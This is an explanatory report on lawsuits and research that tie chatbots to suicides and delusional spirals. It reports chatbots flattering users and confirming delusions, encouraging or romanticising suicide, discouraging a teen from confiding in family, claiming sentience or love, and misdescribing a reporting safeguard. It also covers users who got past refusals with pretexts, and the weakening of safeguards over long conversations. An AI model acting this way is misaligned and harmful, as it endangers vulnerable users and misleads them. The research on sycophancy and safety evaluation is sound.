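In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former marketing executive, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Eberson Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. He believed she was spying on him and trying to poison him. He called ChatGPT "Bobby" and considered it his best friend.

Soelberg showed ChatGPT things he considered evidence. When he suspected that someone had tampered with a bottle, ChatGPT agreed that this looked like a covert attempt to kill him. It said a restaurant receipt contained symbols linked to his mother and a demon. It told him that he was sane and put his risk of delusion at "near zero".

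Soelberg posted many of these exchanges on YouTube and Instagram, so the chatbot's agreement with him is better documented than in most cases, although he chose what to publish. His difficulties began years before ChatGPT was released. Police reports from late 2018 onwards describe alcoholism, suicide threats and suicide attempts. But the chatbot repeatedly confirmed a delusion about his mother, whom he later killed. Unlike the others who died, she had not put any trust in a chatbot herself. The executor of her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2025.

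Jonathan Gavalas, aged 36, died in October 2025 after long conversations with Google's Gemini. His father alleges that Gemini deepened his son's paranoia and delusions and encouraged his suicide, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026). Gemini allegedly called itself Gavalas's wife, sent him to rescue a humanoid robot from a warehouse near Miami's airport, and set a countdown to his death. His father says the conversations also led Gavalas to attempt a mass-casualty attack near the airport.

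Google said that Gemini had given Gavalas crisis referrals. As in the Raine case, both this and the father's account could be true. But the Gavalas complaint describes a longer chain of events, in which Gavalas acted on the chatbot's instructions in the physical world before he died. If that is accurate, it is stronger evidence of influence than messages alone.

### Mathias Habib

Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died in April 2026, and his father sued OpenAI that October. Focal News reports that Habib had used ChatGPT since 2023 for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith. The complaint alleges that after he mentioned a book about the Stoic philosopher Marcus Aurelius, the chatbot took on the role of a philosophy mentor and introduced dark ideas he had not asked about. In late March he asked it whether he should kill himself. His father's lawyers say that it did not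 end the conversation or alert anyone, and that it romanticised the deaths of ancient philosophers.

The lawyers say that Habib was healthy, with no history of mental health problems, and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. If this is right, OpenAI cannot easily argue, as it did about Raine, that he was already at risk before he used the chatbot. But investigators can miss a cause, and a 15-year-old may hide a great deal from his family and the police. Walker's parents had also seen no sign of their son's difficulties.

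There was also little conversation compared with the other cases. Habib's father spoke of "a few conversations" over three months, and said that the words "eudaimonia" (an ancient Greek term for living well) and "flourishing" had come up 32 times in three sessions. The chatbot may have been only a minor influence, or chatbots may be able to affect a vulnerable teenager faster than the cases with thousands of messages suggest. Nearly all the public evidence comes from the family and its lawyers, and it is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

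Many of the suits concern GPT-4o, but Habib's conversations about suicide took place more than a month after OpenAI withdrew that model, so he was presumably using a newer one. If the complaint quotes the conversations fairly, replacing GPT-4o did not remove the problem.

### What the chatbots allegedly did

The accounts describe five kinds of behaviour, and most cases involve more than one.

| Alleged behaviour | Cases in which it appears |
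|---|---|
| Encouraging suicide or presenting it as meaningful | The Belgian man, Gavalas, Habib, Shamblin |
| Giving information about methods | Raine, Walker, Lacey, Enneking |
| Discouraging the person from telling their family | Raine |
| Confirming a delusion | The Belgian man, Soelberg, Gavalas, Ceccanti |
| Continuing without bringing in a human | Raine, Habib, Walker, Enneking |

Lacey (17), Shamblin (23), Enneking (26) and Ceccanti (48) died in the summer of 2025, and their families are among those suing OpenAI. Their ages are from The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

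The most serious allegation is that chatbots encouraged suicide, and it covers very different kinds of messages. Shamblin's family cites messages the chatbot sent within hours of his death that appear to approve of it directly. Habib's lawyers point to admiring descriptions of how Seneca died. A history teacher might give the same descriptions harmlessly, but they can be dangerous to someone who has just asked whether to go on living.

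A chatbot's answer about suicide methods can do harm even when it is accurate. More accurate answers would have helped the man with bromism and the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, but not Walker. The better response to him was to withhold the information, but it was hard for the software to recognise that a request supposedly made for research was about the boy himself. Companies can reply that some of these facts are available elsewhere. That weakens the claim that a chatbot was necessary for a death, but a person in crisis may not have looked elsewhere, and a website does not answer follow-up questions.

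Raine's case is the clearest example of a chatbot allegedly discouraging someone from confiding in family. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports his parents' claim that ChatGPT systematically isolated him from the people he loved. According to the complaint, ChatGPT told Raine that his brother knew only the side of him that Raine had chosen to show. OpenAI says that many of ChatGPT's referrals pointed him towards people he trusted.

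Secrecy can also develop without any such advice. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who died in February 2025, told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but not her therapist, her parents or her best friend, according to Chatterjee (2026), in *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*. The chatbot, which she had set up as a therapist called Harry, told her to seek more help. Her parents found the conversations five months after her death. The chatbot could only give advice, which she was free to ignore, while a human therapist could also have asked about her safety at the next appointment or, in an emergency, contacted someone.

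A chatbot can confirm a delusion without mentioning suicide. Most of the published messages to Soelberg concern his mother and the supposed plot against him. According to his family's suit, Ceccanti went to hospital with a psychotic episode, then resumed using ChatGPT and stopped therapy before he died. A safeguard that reacts only to talk of self-harm would miss much of what happened in both cases.

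The fifth behaviour is partly a failure to act. The coroner in Walker's case observed that ChatGPT seemed to show some concern about why he was asking but did not stop. Enneking's family alleges that he asked when OpenAI would report a conversation, and ChatGPT replied that OpenAI would do so only for imminent plans with specific details. The family say he later supplied such details and nobody intervened. If this account is accurate, ChatGPT described a protection that did not exist or did not work.

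Ending a conversation also carries a risk, because some people tell a chatbot things they have told nobody else, and stopping could leave them more alone. The families' argument is strongest in cases where the software had recorded clear signs of danger many times and a human could still have stepped in.

### Authority, confidant or loved one

Habib used the chatbot as an oracle when he asked it whether he should kill himself. His lawyers described it as a philosophy mentor, which also fits the idea that he treated it as an authority.

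Soelberg, too, treated ChatGPT partly as an authority. He asked it to judge evidence and his own sanity, and it answered as confidently as an expert. But he mostly accepted judgments that agreed with what he already believed. The published exchanges don't show whether he would have believed a chatbot that told him his mother was innocent, or concluded that it was part of the plot.

Deference explains much less in Raine's case. If he had deferred to ChatGPT, he would have followed its repeated advice to seek help. OpenAI says he invented a pretext to get past ChatGPT's refusals, which suggests he treated it as an obstacle rather than an authority. Walker also invented a pretext, and he is only known to have used ChatGPT to get information.

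Raine seems to have trusted ChatGPT as a confidant. This kind of trust depends less on whether answers are correct than on whether the listener is available, patient and discreet. Someone can reject a confidant's advice and still be moved by their acceptance, so his resistance to the referrals does not show that the rest of the conversation had no effect on him. Rottenberg's case is similar, although she also gave her chatbot a professional role. The case of a woman whose mother sued OpenAI in 2026 also appears similar. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports that the daughter confided in ChatGPT on the night she died.

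In the Raine case, OpenAI's defence points out that its help pages tell users to verify ChatGPT's output before relying on it. That advice is sensible for a court citation or a drug dose, but it poorly suits a chatbot used as a confidant. If ChatGPT tells a teenager that it understands him better than his family does, he has nothing to check.

Setzer, Gavalas and Gordon all treated their chatbots as someone they loved. In early 2024 Gordon told ChatGPT that he loved it, just to see its reply, and it answered, "I appreciate you too." By 2025 it was answering that it loved him too, Cole reports. They used pet names for each other, and it sometimes called itself his "digital father". This shows that a chatbot's replies to the same words can become more affectionate over time. But two replies to one man don't prove that OpenAI's newer model invited more attachment, since a year of shared conversation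 could also have changed the response.

In Gavalas's case, love and obedience may have been hard to separate. His father describes a man who carried out missions, seemingly in submission to an authority, but apparently to free someone he believed to be his wife. Showing him that Gemini made factual mistakes might not have ended his attachment, because people don't usually leave a spouse for being wrong. The Belgian man's attachment to Eliza similarly combined a promise of a shared life with a belief in what AI could do for the planet.

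These roles come from excerpts selected by lawyers, relatives or the users, and the full records might show different ones. The roles also changed over time. Raine began with homework, Habib with schoolwork and photo captions, and Gordon with silly stories and questions about how much a rhinoceros weighs. A warning shown when they opened their accounts would have reached them while they were still using the chatbot as a tool, long before they confided in it or loved it.

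## How can a long conversation deepen a delusion or a suicidal crisis?

People who develop delusions while using a chatbot often begin with ordinary requests, as Raine and Habib did. In early 2025 Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, started using a chatbot for office work. Within weeks he believed he was living in a false universe. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) reports that Torres, who survived, took more ketamine and cut ties with his family on the chatbot's advice.

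*An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) describes this slow drift from everyday use as typical of what the media call "AI psychosis". It uses the term "AI-associated psychosis" instead, because nobody has established that chatbots cause the condition. Researchers also use the term "delusional spiral" for a long exchange in which a user and a chatbot take turns reinforcing a false belief.

### How the feedback works

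Suppose a man notices that his phone battery drains quickly and starts to suspect that his employer is listening to his calls. He asks a chatbot whether this is possible. Training on human ratings has made the chatbot likely to agree with users, so it replies that his suspicion makes sense and that he is good at spotting patterns.

When he writes again, the software gives the model the earlier messages along with the new one. The model then continues a conversation in which the assistant has already agreed with him, so it is more likely to agree again than to reverse itself. The man may count the reply as a second opinion, but the chatbot has not examined the phone and has only his account of it. After five such replies he may feel he has more evidence, but he still has only one observation, a weak battery.

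He may next ask how to prove that the company is listening, although he first asked whether it was. He may also stop discussing his suspicion with his sister, who would have pointed out that the phone is four years old. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) places this withdrawal in the third of four proposed phases, when the belief hardens and the chatbot becomes the user's only confidant.

Despair can grow in a similar way. If someone writes that their family would be better off without them and the chatbot accepts the claim, its next reply can build on that false premise. A good reply takes the pain seriously without accepting the claim. Clinicians who treat psychosis similarly acknowledge what the patient feels but avoid endorsing the delusion, an approach known as non-collusive empathy.

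Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delusion*, tested what happens when a distressed chatbot user is also delusional. They created 30 fictional people from 40 reported cases. A language model played each one in 16-turn conversations with six chatbots, and every conversation ended in talk of harming oneself or others. In half of the paired conditions, the person also held a delusion, such as believing that self-harm served a spiritual purpose.

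The chatbots recognised distress about equally often in both conditions, but some were up to 4.5 times less likely to direct a deluded person to help. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, advised a distressed person to seek help but told a deluded one that the same self-harm was meaningful. The failures were correlated with how far the chatbot had accepted the person's premises, not with how warmly it had responded to their feelings.

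### When agreement counts as evidence

Chandra and colleagues built a mathematical model of the step in which a user takes agreement as confirmation. To test whether a spiral requires careless thinking, they made the user in the model an ideal Bayesian, who updates her beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes.

The user wants to know which of two claims is true, for example whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. She starts by giving each a 50% chance. In every round she states one of the claims, with a probability equal to her current belief in it. The chatbot then draws two facts, each with a 3/5 chance of pointing to the true claim. An impartial chatbot reports one of them at random, while a sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the claim she just stated, making it up if necessary. She then updates her belief, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

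Her odds are the probability of the false claim divided by the probability of the true one. Under her assumption, a report that favours the false claim multiplies these odds by

(3/5) ÷ (2/5) = 1.5

One such report raises her confidence in the false claim from 50% to 60%, and five raise it to 88%. After twelve, the odds are about 130 to 1, and she is more than 99% sure of it. Each report for the true claim cancels one for the false claim, so her confidence depends on how many more reports support the false one.

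If the chatbot always agreed with her, its twelve reports would carry no information, and she should still give the false claim a 50% chance of being true. If she knew that exactly half of its replies were flattery, each agreement with the false claim should multiply her odds by only 0.8 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.14, and twelve would raise her estimate to 83%. Her mistake is treating the chatbot's choice of facts as independent of what she said, though her arithmetic is correct in each case.

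The spiral arises because her belief also affects what she says next. At 60% belief, she is more likely to repeat the false claim, and a flattering reply then strengthens her belief in it. The chatbot is not trying to convince her of anything, and a different first remark could have led her towards the truth.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds each for every level of chatbot sycophancy. The simulated user became 99% sure of the false claim in half the conversations when the chatbot was always sycophantic, but almost never when it was impartial. Even sycophancy in one reply out of ten raised the rate significantly, and the researchers cite an estimate that leading models are sycophantic 50% to 70% of the time.

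They then tried two remedies. One was to stop the chatbot from inventing facts, which reduced spirals but did not end them, because the chatbot could still choose which true fact to report. When the user voices the false claim, at least one of the two facts supports the claim 64% of the time (1 − 0.6 × 0.6), so the chatbot can report a supporting fact that often, whereas an impartial chatbot would do so only 40% of the time.

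The other remedy was to tell the user that the chatbot might be flattering her and let her estimate how often it did. This lowered the rate at every level of sycophancy. She spotted constant flattery quickly, but occasional flattery still misled her more often than an impartial chatbot would have. Torres also came to suspect that his chatbot was flattering him, but his delusion continued.

The remaining danger to this informed user is small, because someone who weighs evidence correctly can rarely be both very confident and wrong. Her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the false claim is at most 1 in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers equally likely. Chandra and colleagues answer that even a rate of 0.1% would affect a million people among a billion users.

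The model is better at explaining how a belief grows than how it begins. If a user initially gave the false claim odds of 1 to 999, the chatbot would have to agree with it 29 more times than it disagreed before she became 99% sure. She would rarely voice the claim, so flattery would mostly push her towards the truth. The model also assumes that the user's only source of information is the chatbot. A real person who asks a friend or reads a newspaper gets evidence that the chatbot did not select, but loses this protection if outside contact shrinks.

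### What 19 people's conversations contain

Evidence from real delusional spirals comes mainly from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026). The study covers 391,562 messages from 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. Half of the 4,761 conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the average was 82, so the longer half must contain more than 90% of the messages.

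The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up a list of 28 codes to label messages. Some describe things the user does, such as expressing a delusion or suicidal thoughts, and others describe things the chatbot does, such as claiming feelings or dismissing contrary evidence. The researchers then used a Gemini model to score how well each code fitted each message, from 0 to 10, given the three messages before it. A match needed a score of 7 for most codes and 9 for the most sensitive ones.

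To check this, people labelled 560 of the same messages without seeing the model's answers. The model's labels matched the majority label 77.9% of the time, and matched people's labels about as well as those labels matched each other. Two researchers then read every message that the model had marked as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 of 81 suicidal messages, but only 82 of 133 violent ones. Nobody corrected the other codes by hand, so those percentages are approximate.

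More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy. Moore and colleagues also give a figure of more than 70%, probably because that one gives each participant equal weight. Both figures include mild behaviour, such as restating what the user has said, which good listeners also do. More worryingly, 37.5% of the chatbots' messages attributed great significance to the user or the user's ideas. In 21.2%, the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient. Users expressed delusions in 15.5% of their messages.

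The chatbots responded inconsistently to people in crisis. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots acknowledged their feelings in 66.2% of cases, discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4%, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%, or about seven cases. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots discouraged violence in only 16.7% of cases. They encouraged it in a third of cases according to the paper's chart and introduction, but in 17% according to the main text. The 17% may be the share of cases in which they discouraged violence, reported by mistake.

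Conversations lasted more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest as after other messages, and over 50% longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient. Such messages may have kept people talking, but people already absorbed in a conversation may also have been more likely to exchange them.

These 19 people are a highly selected group. Many came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, others answered a call for volunteers, and journalists referred some. Moore and colleagues left out non-English logs and logs that showed no signs of delusion. The study had no comparison group and no medical diagnoses, and GPT-4o produced most of the messages. We therefore cannot tell from these logs how common spirals are, or whether people who stay well get less flattery.

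### Do safeguards weaken as a conversation grows?

OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards work less well in extended conversations, according to *OpenAI data suggests 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly*. Single-message tests cannot detect this decline. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) adds that each reply may look harmless even when the whole conversation shows someone losing touch with reality.

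Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) therefore replayed real conversations to other models in *DelusionEval*. They selected 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages from the logs of 18 people. After each user message, they gave a model the original conversation up to that point and had it write the next reply. GPT-5.1 then judged whether the reply showed a particular behaviour. They did not add the replies to the conversation, so every model received the same messages.

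To measure the effect of length, they put earlier messages from the same conversation in front of these stretches. They tested GPT-5.4, which had discouraged self-harm more reliably than the other companies' models. In conversations with suicidal thoughts, it failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of replies without earlier messages and in 41.1% with 350 earlier messages added.

Some of these failures may be less serious than they seem, because the score covers every reply in a stretch, including replies to messages that may not have called for a warning. The stretches also came from only six people. The longer test used only conversations with at least 350 earlier messages, so the two percentages come from partly different conversations.

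For every 100 messages added to a conversation, GPT-5.4's replies were about 4 percentage points less likely to discourage harm, 4 points more likely to contain delusional content, and 6 points more likely to express a bond with the user. These estimates adjust for how often the chatbot had shown the same behaviour earlier in the conversation, so imitation of its own past replies does not fully explain the changes. Conversation length had no clear effect on flattery or on assistance with harm.

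### Where newer models improved

The table gives the share of replies that showed each behaviour in the replayed conversations. Higher is better only in the last column.

| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Claimed sentience | Expressed romantic interest | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 85.4% | 81.1% | 90.8% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5% | 18.1% | 35.2% | 16.6% |
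| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 45.4% | 50.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 21.1% | 70.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9% | 24.2% | 10.7% | 52.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 31.1% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8% | 56.3% | 58.2% | 25.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 59.2% | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 71.9% | 37.4% |

The original chatbots' replies are a misleading baseline because the researchers chose stretches where the chatbot had behaved in the ways they wanted to study, so almost any new reply would look better. GPT-4o itself endorsed far fewer delusions on a second run. The replay also left out ChatGPT's memory and hidden instructions, which may have made the original conversations worse.

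OpenAI's models got worse from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o, then much better. GPT-5.4 almost never endorsed a delusion or assisted self-harm, but it still discouraged violence in only about half of the relevant replies and discussed themes such as awakening or machine consciousness in 41% of the replies in tests for this. Google's newer model endorsed fewer delusions than its predecessor but expressed romantic interest just as often. Claude Opus 4.7 is larger and newer than Haiku 4.5, but it expressed romantic interest nearly three times as often and did slightly worse in the other three columns.

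Letting models reason at length before replying made little difference. One Qwen model's reasoning justified playing along on the grounds that, although the model shouldn't claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, it was alive within the story through the user's love.

Aquilina and colleagues simulated conversations with deluded users. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5, a newer OpenAI model, endorsed delusions in fewer than 5% of replies, compared with 41% to 61% for the four open models. These conversations were short, and Haiku 4.5 did worse on the real histories in *DelusionEval*, so simulated users may be easier to handle than real ones.

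For later models, most of the evidence comes from the companies that make them. In tests of requests with a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to single messages 98.6% of the time, but only 86% in longer conversations. *Section 8*, an outside summary of an Anthropic safety report, gives 94% for Claude Mythos Preview in longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 64% for Opus 4.6. It attributes the gain to updated grading, so part of it may come from the new scoring rather than better responses.

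Progress since then has been uneven. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 got somewhat worse at discussing suicide and self-harm, and that new instructions in its own app largely solved the problem. Businesses that build their own products on the model would not automatically have those instructions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the next version's safety results in longer conversations as about level with those of Mythos 5. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is safer than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in severe cases where the danger lies in the wider context rather than an explicit request. No published replay test appears to cover GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5.1.

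Data from real use are less encouraging. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examined 14,420 health conversations with ChatGPT in four countries. The share rated high-risk rose with each major model, from GPT-3.5 through GPT-4o and GPT-5 to GPT-5.1. Often, earlier in the conversation or in a previous one, users had mentioned the fact that made an answer dangerous, such as an ulcer or suicidal thoughts. Newer models may refuse less and keep people talking longer, which could explain the rise. But people may also have asked them harder questions, and unlike a replay, this comparison did not give every model the same messages.

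### Does the user drive the spiral?

A person who is becoming delusional may steer any conversation towards the delusion, and the chatbot may only echo what the person says. None of this evidence rules that out. People have built delusions around radio and television, which could not answer them, and contradicting a delusion often fails to weaken it. If this is what happens, the same people would have become just as ill with a chatbot that disagreed.

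Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tested this on almost the same set of chat logs. They labelled whether each message endorsed a delusion, then estimated how strongly earlier messages from the user and the chatbot predicted the next one. A model in which users and chatbots influenced each other fitted the data much better than one in which chatbots had no influence on users.

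A delusional message from the user strongly affected the chatbot, but the effect halved in less than one turn. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer. The chatbot's cumulative effect on itself was the strongest. On average, its earlier delusional messages roughly tripled the odds that its next message would be delusional, while raising the odds for the user's next message by about half. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel that keeps a delusion going after the user starts it.

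This is evidence that the chatbot does more than echo the user, but it doesn't prove that the chatbot's replies make the user's later messages more delusional. The chatbot responds to the full wording of the user's last message, while the statistical model has only a yes-or-no label for that message. A reply could help predict the user's next message because it reflects how absorbed the user already was. A sleepless night could also make a user's messages more delusional for hours, and the chatbot's replies could become more delusional in response.

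Replay tests, which send the same users' messages to different chatbots, are evidence against part of the objection. Grok 4.20 endorsed delusions in 62.3% of its replies and GPT-5.4 in 1.2%. A chatbot's replies therefore depend on more than what the user writes, and developers have a great deal of control over them.

But a replay cannot show what the user would have done next. If GPT-5.4 urges a man to doubt his theory, the next message in the test is still the one he wrote after GPT-4o had praised it. He might instead have calmed down, argued until the model agreed with him, or moved to another chatbot. The test also starts from conversations that had already gone wrong with an older model, and with a newer one they might never have reached that point.

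Finding out how a long conversation deepens a delusion would require an experiment that varies a chatbot's responses to people who are becoming delusional, which Mehta and colleagues consider unethical. Simulations are the nearest substitute. In *AI Psychosis* (2026), delusional language grew much less when the chatbot's replies took into account how delusional the user's current language was. However, the users in such simulations are programs, which may give up a belief more easily than a person would.

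## Do chatbots cause suicides, or are they used by people already at risk?

Both can be true of the same death, because a conversation with a chatbot can push someone already at risk closer to suicide. It can also dissuade them. Much of the public argument confuses three claims about what a chatbot did, and each needs different evidence.

### Present, contributing or decisive

The weakest claim is that the person used a chatbot shortly before they died. An account history is enough to prove this, and police proved it in Luca Walker's case.

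A stronger claim is that the chatbot contributed, because something it wrote worsened the person's despair or isolation, or furthered their plans. To support this, investigators need the messages in the order they were sent, to see whether the person's thinking changed after a reply. They also need to know what else was happening in the person's life. Sophie Rottenberg's chatbot, for example, advised her to seek more help, so we can't conclude much about whether it made her worse just from the fact that she used it.

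The strongest claim is that the person would not have died without the chatbot. Courts have their own version of this test for causation. As in Bowen Wan's case, we cannot tell from a transcript what would have happened without the chatbot. A chatbot may also contribute to a death without being decisive, for instance by adding to pressures that would have led to it anyway.

The answer also depends on what the chatbot is compared with. In September 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, estimated that about 1,500 ChatGPT users die by suicide each week. "We probably didn't save their lives," he said, according to Fortune (2025). Altman was comparing ChatGPT with a better chatbot, which might have prevented some of those deaths. ChatGPT could fall short of that better chatbot even if it left nobody worse off than they would have been with no chatbot.

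For groups of people, researchers can estimate how many deaths would not have happened by comparing death rates. Suppose people in crisis who use a chatbot die *R* times as often as otherwise identical people who don't. If *R* is above 1, the excess share of the users' deaths is

(*R* − 1) ÷ *R*

If *R* = 1.25, a fifth of the deaths are excess, but the formula does not show which ones. It also gives only the net effect, so *R* would be 1 if a chatbot prevented 100 deaths and caused 100 others.

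### How many deaths would happen anyway?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, so that is about 1.2 million people a week.

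OpenAI does not seem to have published a newer percentage. Its *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported an increase to 900 million weekly users in February 2026 but did not give the share in crisis. If the share is still 0.15%, about 1.8 million of the 1.2 billion weekly users that OpenAI reported in September 2026 would have such conversations.

The estimate is rough because, as OpenAI warns, a system sensitive enough to find rare conversations also flags some harmless ones. Suppose only 0.06% of users showed these signs, and the system caught 80% of them but also wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 other users. It would flag about 0.15% of users, two-thirds of them wrongly. OpenAI gives no error rates, so outsiders cannot tell how close this example is to the truth. The estimate also misses people who only hint at their intentions or never mention them.

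The number also doesn't show that ChatGPT makes people suicidal. Suicidal thoughts are common, and Platformer reports that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 seriously considered suicide in 2024.

To see how many users would die if chatbots had no effect, one can apply the world suicide rate to them. The World Health Organization (WHO) put it at 8.9 per 100,000 people in 2021, according to IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025). For 800 million users, that gives

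800,000,000 × 8.9 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 71,000 deaths a year

or about 1,370 a week, close to Altman's figure. For 1.2 billion users it gives about 107,000 a year. The real numbers could be considerably higher or lower, since ChatGPT's users differ from the world's population in age, income and country. The world rate is itself partly a product of modelling. WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use* explains that about 61% of suicides occur in countries without good enough death records to count them directly.

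Suppose that one in ten of those 71,000 people told ChatGPT about their suicidal thoughts shortly before they died. More than 7,000 deaths a year would then follow such a conversation, even if ChatGPT influenced none of them. The publicly known cases include 14 people who had used ChatGPT. Even a hundred times that number would not be enough on its own to show that chatbots cause suicides.

Press reports are also a weak basis for counting such cases. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* reviewed 71 articles that described 36 cases of psychiatric harm. According to the review, descriptions of users as dependent on a chatbot came from journalists and relatives, not from a validated measure.

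But the same arithmetic cannot show that chatbots are harmless. If they raised the suicide rate among 800 million users by 1%, about 700 more people would die each year, an increase that would be very hard to see in the statistics. The world rate fell by about 1% between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released. WHO's latest global estimates end in 2021, so they do not cover any of the period since then.

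### What clinical records contain

Hospital records are less selective than lawsuits and news stories. The psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard and two colleagues searched the notes of 53,974 psychiatric patients in one Danish region, covering September 2022 to June 2025. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 alternative spellings, and found at least one of these terms in the notes of 126 patients.

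The researchers judged that 38 of these patients had used chatbots in ways that might have harmed their mental health. Eleven cases mainly involved delusions and six involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The definition of possible harm was broad enough to include asking a chatbot about suicide methods, so some of the six cases may show only that a suicidal patient had used a chatbot.

The same records described 32 patients who used chatbots in apparently constructive ways, such as for company or to learn about their illness. Staff had not systematically asked patients about chatbots, so neither number shows how common harm or benefit is. Notes describing possible harm became more frequent over time, according to Aarhus University's *New research*, but chatbot use and doctors' awareness of it were also growing.

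A larger American study, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026), looked only at psychosis. The researchers searched the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at a medical centre in Tennessee and found 28 whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use. They judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of these cases, and that it seemed to have set off symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three.

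Those figures suggest that chatbots mostly affect people who are already ill. But 17 of the 28 patients were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 psychotic patients whose notes mentioned ordinary chatbot use, such as looking up recipes. Both groups had a median age in the late twenties, so age does not explain the gap. Perhaps people are especially vulnerable when psychosis begins. Doctors may also ask more questions about a first episode and so hear about the chatbot more often.

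Most of the 28 people had already received some psychiatric treatment, and 25 had taken psychiatric medication. So a person can have a long history of other psychiatric problems and still develop psychosis for the first time while using a chatbot.

Bergson and colleagues note that their 28 patients make up 0.013% of the total, which matches OpenAI's estimate that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The match is probably a coincidence, since the first figure is a share of patients over more than three years and the second is a share of messages. The study reports nothing about suicides after chatbot use.

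Doctors who know a patient well can sometimes weigh several causes together. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, doctors concluded that the chatbot was one of several interacting factors in their patient's illness, though not the main cause. Their conclusion rests on clinical judgment of a single case.

### Surveys and online posts

*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* reports a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves, and 13.0% said one had encouraged suicidal thoughts. Younger adolescents reported this more often. These rates are alarming, but they depend on how each teenager understood the exchange, since a dark role-play and a direct suggestion could both count as encouragement.

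*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* reports that, among 20,847 American adults, those who used generative AI daily had 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. If a quarter of other adults had depression this severe, about 30% of daily users would. The survey cannot show whether the depression or the AI use came first. The review of adolescent studies describes one that followed people over time and found that depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on AI, partly because people wanted company or escape.

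*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing the effect of chatbots. It studied 1,984 Reddit users who wrote about having a Replika, a chatbot sold as a companion, and compared each person's posts in the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum. It also compared them with similar people from forums about ChatGPT and its rivals, forums about voice assistants, and forums unrelated to AI.

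The share of posts with suicidal language rose 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points more among Replika users than in each of the three comparison groups. Yuan and colleagues matched the groups on their earlier posting habits, vocabulary and signs of distress, then compared changes within each group. This removes the effect of stable differences between the groups, such as a lifelong tendency to depression.

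This method cannot remove the effect of something else that changed just as people joined the forum. For example, a man whose wife has died may download Replika and have suicidal thoughts because of her death. The data give this explanation some support, because grief-related language also rose compared with two of the three groups. People may also have used Replika for months before posting about it.

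Yuan and colleagues used an automatic classifier to detect suicidal language, and did not measure attempts or deaths. Their results also provide little evidence about general chatbots, because people in the ChatGPT forums served as a comparison group. The Replika users did worse than that group.

### Evidence that chatbots help

The best evidence of benefit comes from chatbots designed for therapy. Heinz and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 210 patients who had depression, anxiety or related conditions. *The Digital Mirror* cites it as evidence that a month with a purpose-built AI therapist can help. There is also some evidence that older therapy chatbots help. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* describes a two-week trial in which depression fell more among students who used a chatbot called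 Woebot than among students who received only information, but anxiety did not improve significantly more in the Woebot group.

Trials this small cannot measure an effect on suicide. Even if the 210 patients had ten times the world suicide rate, a suicide would occur in only about one of every 64 such trials.

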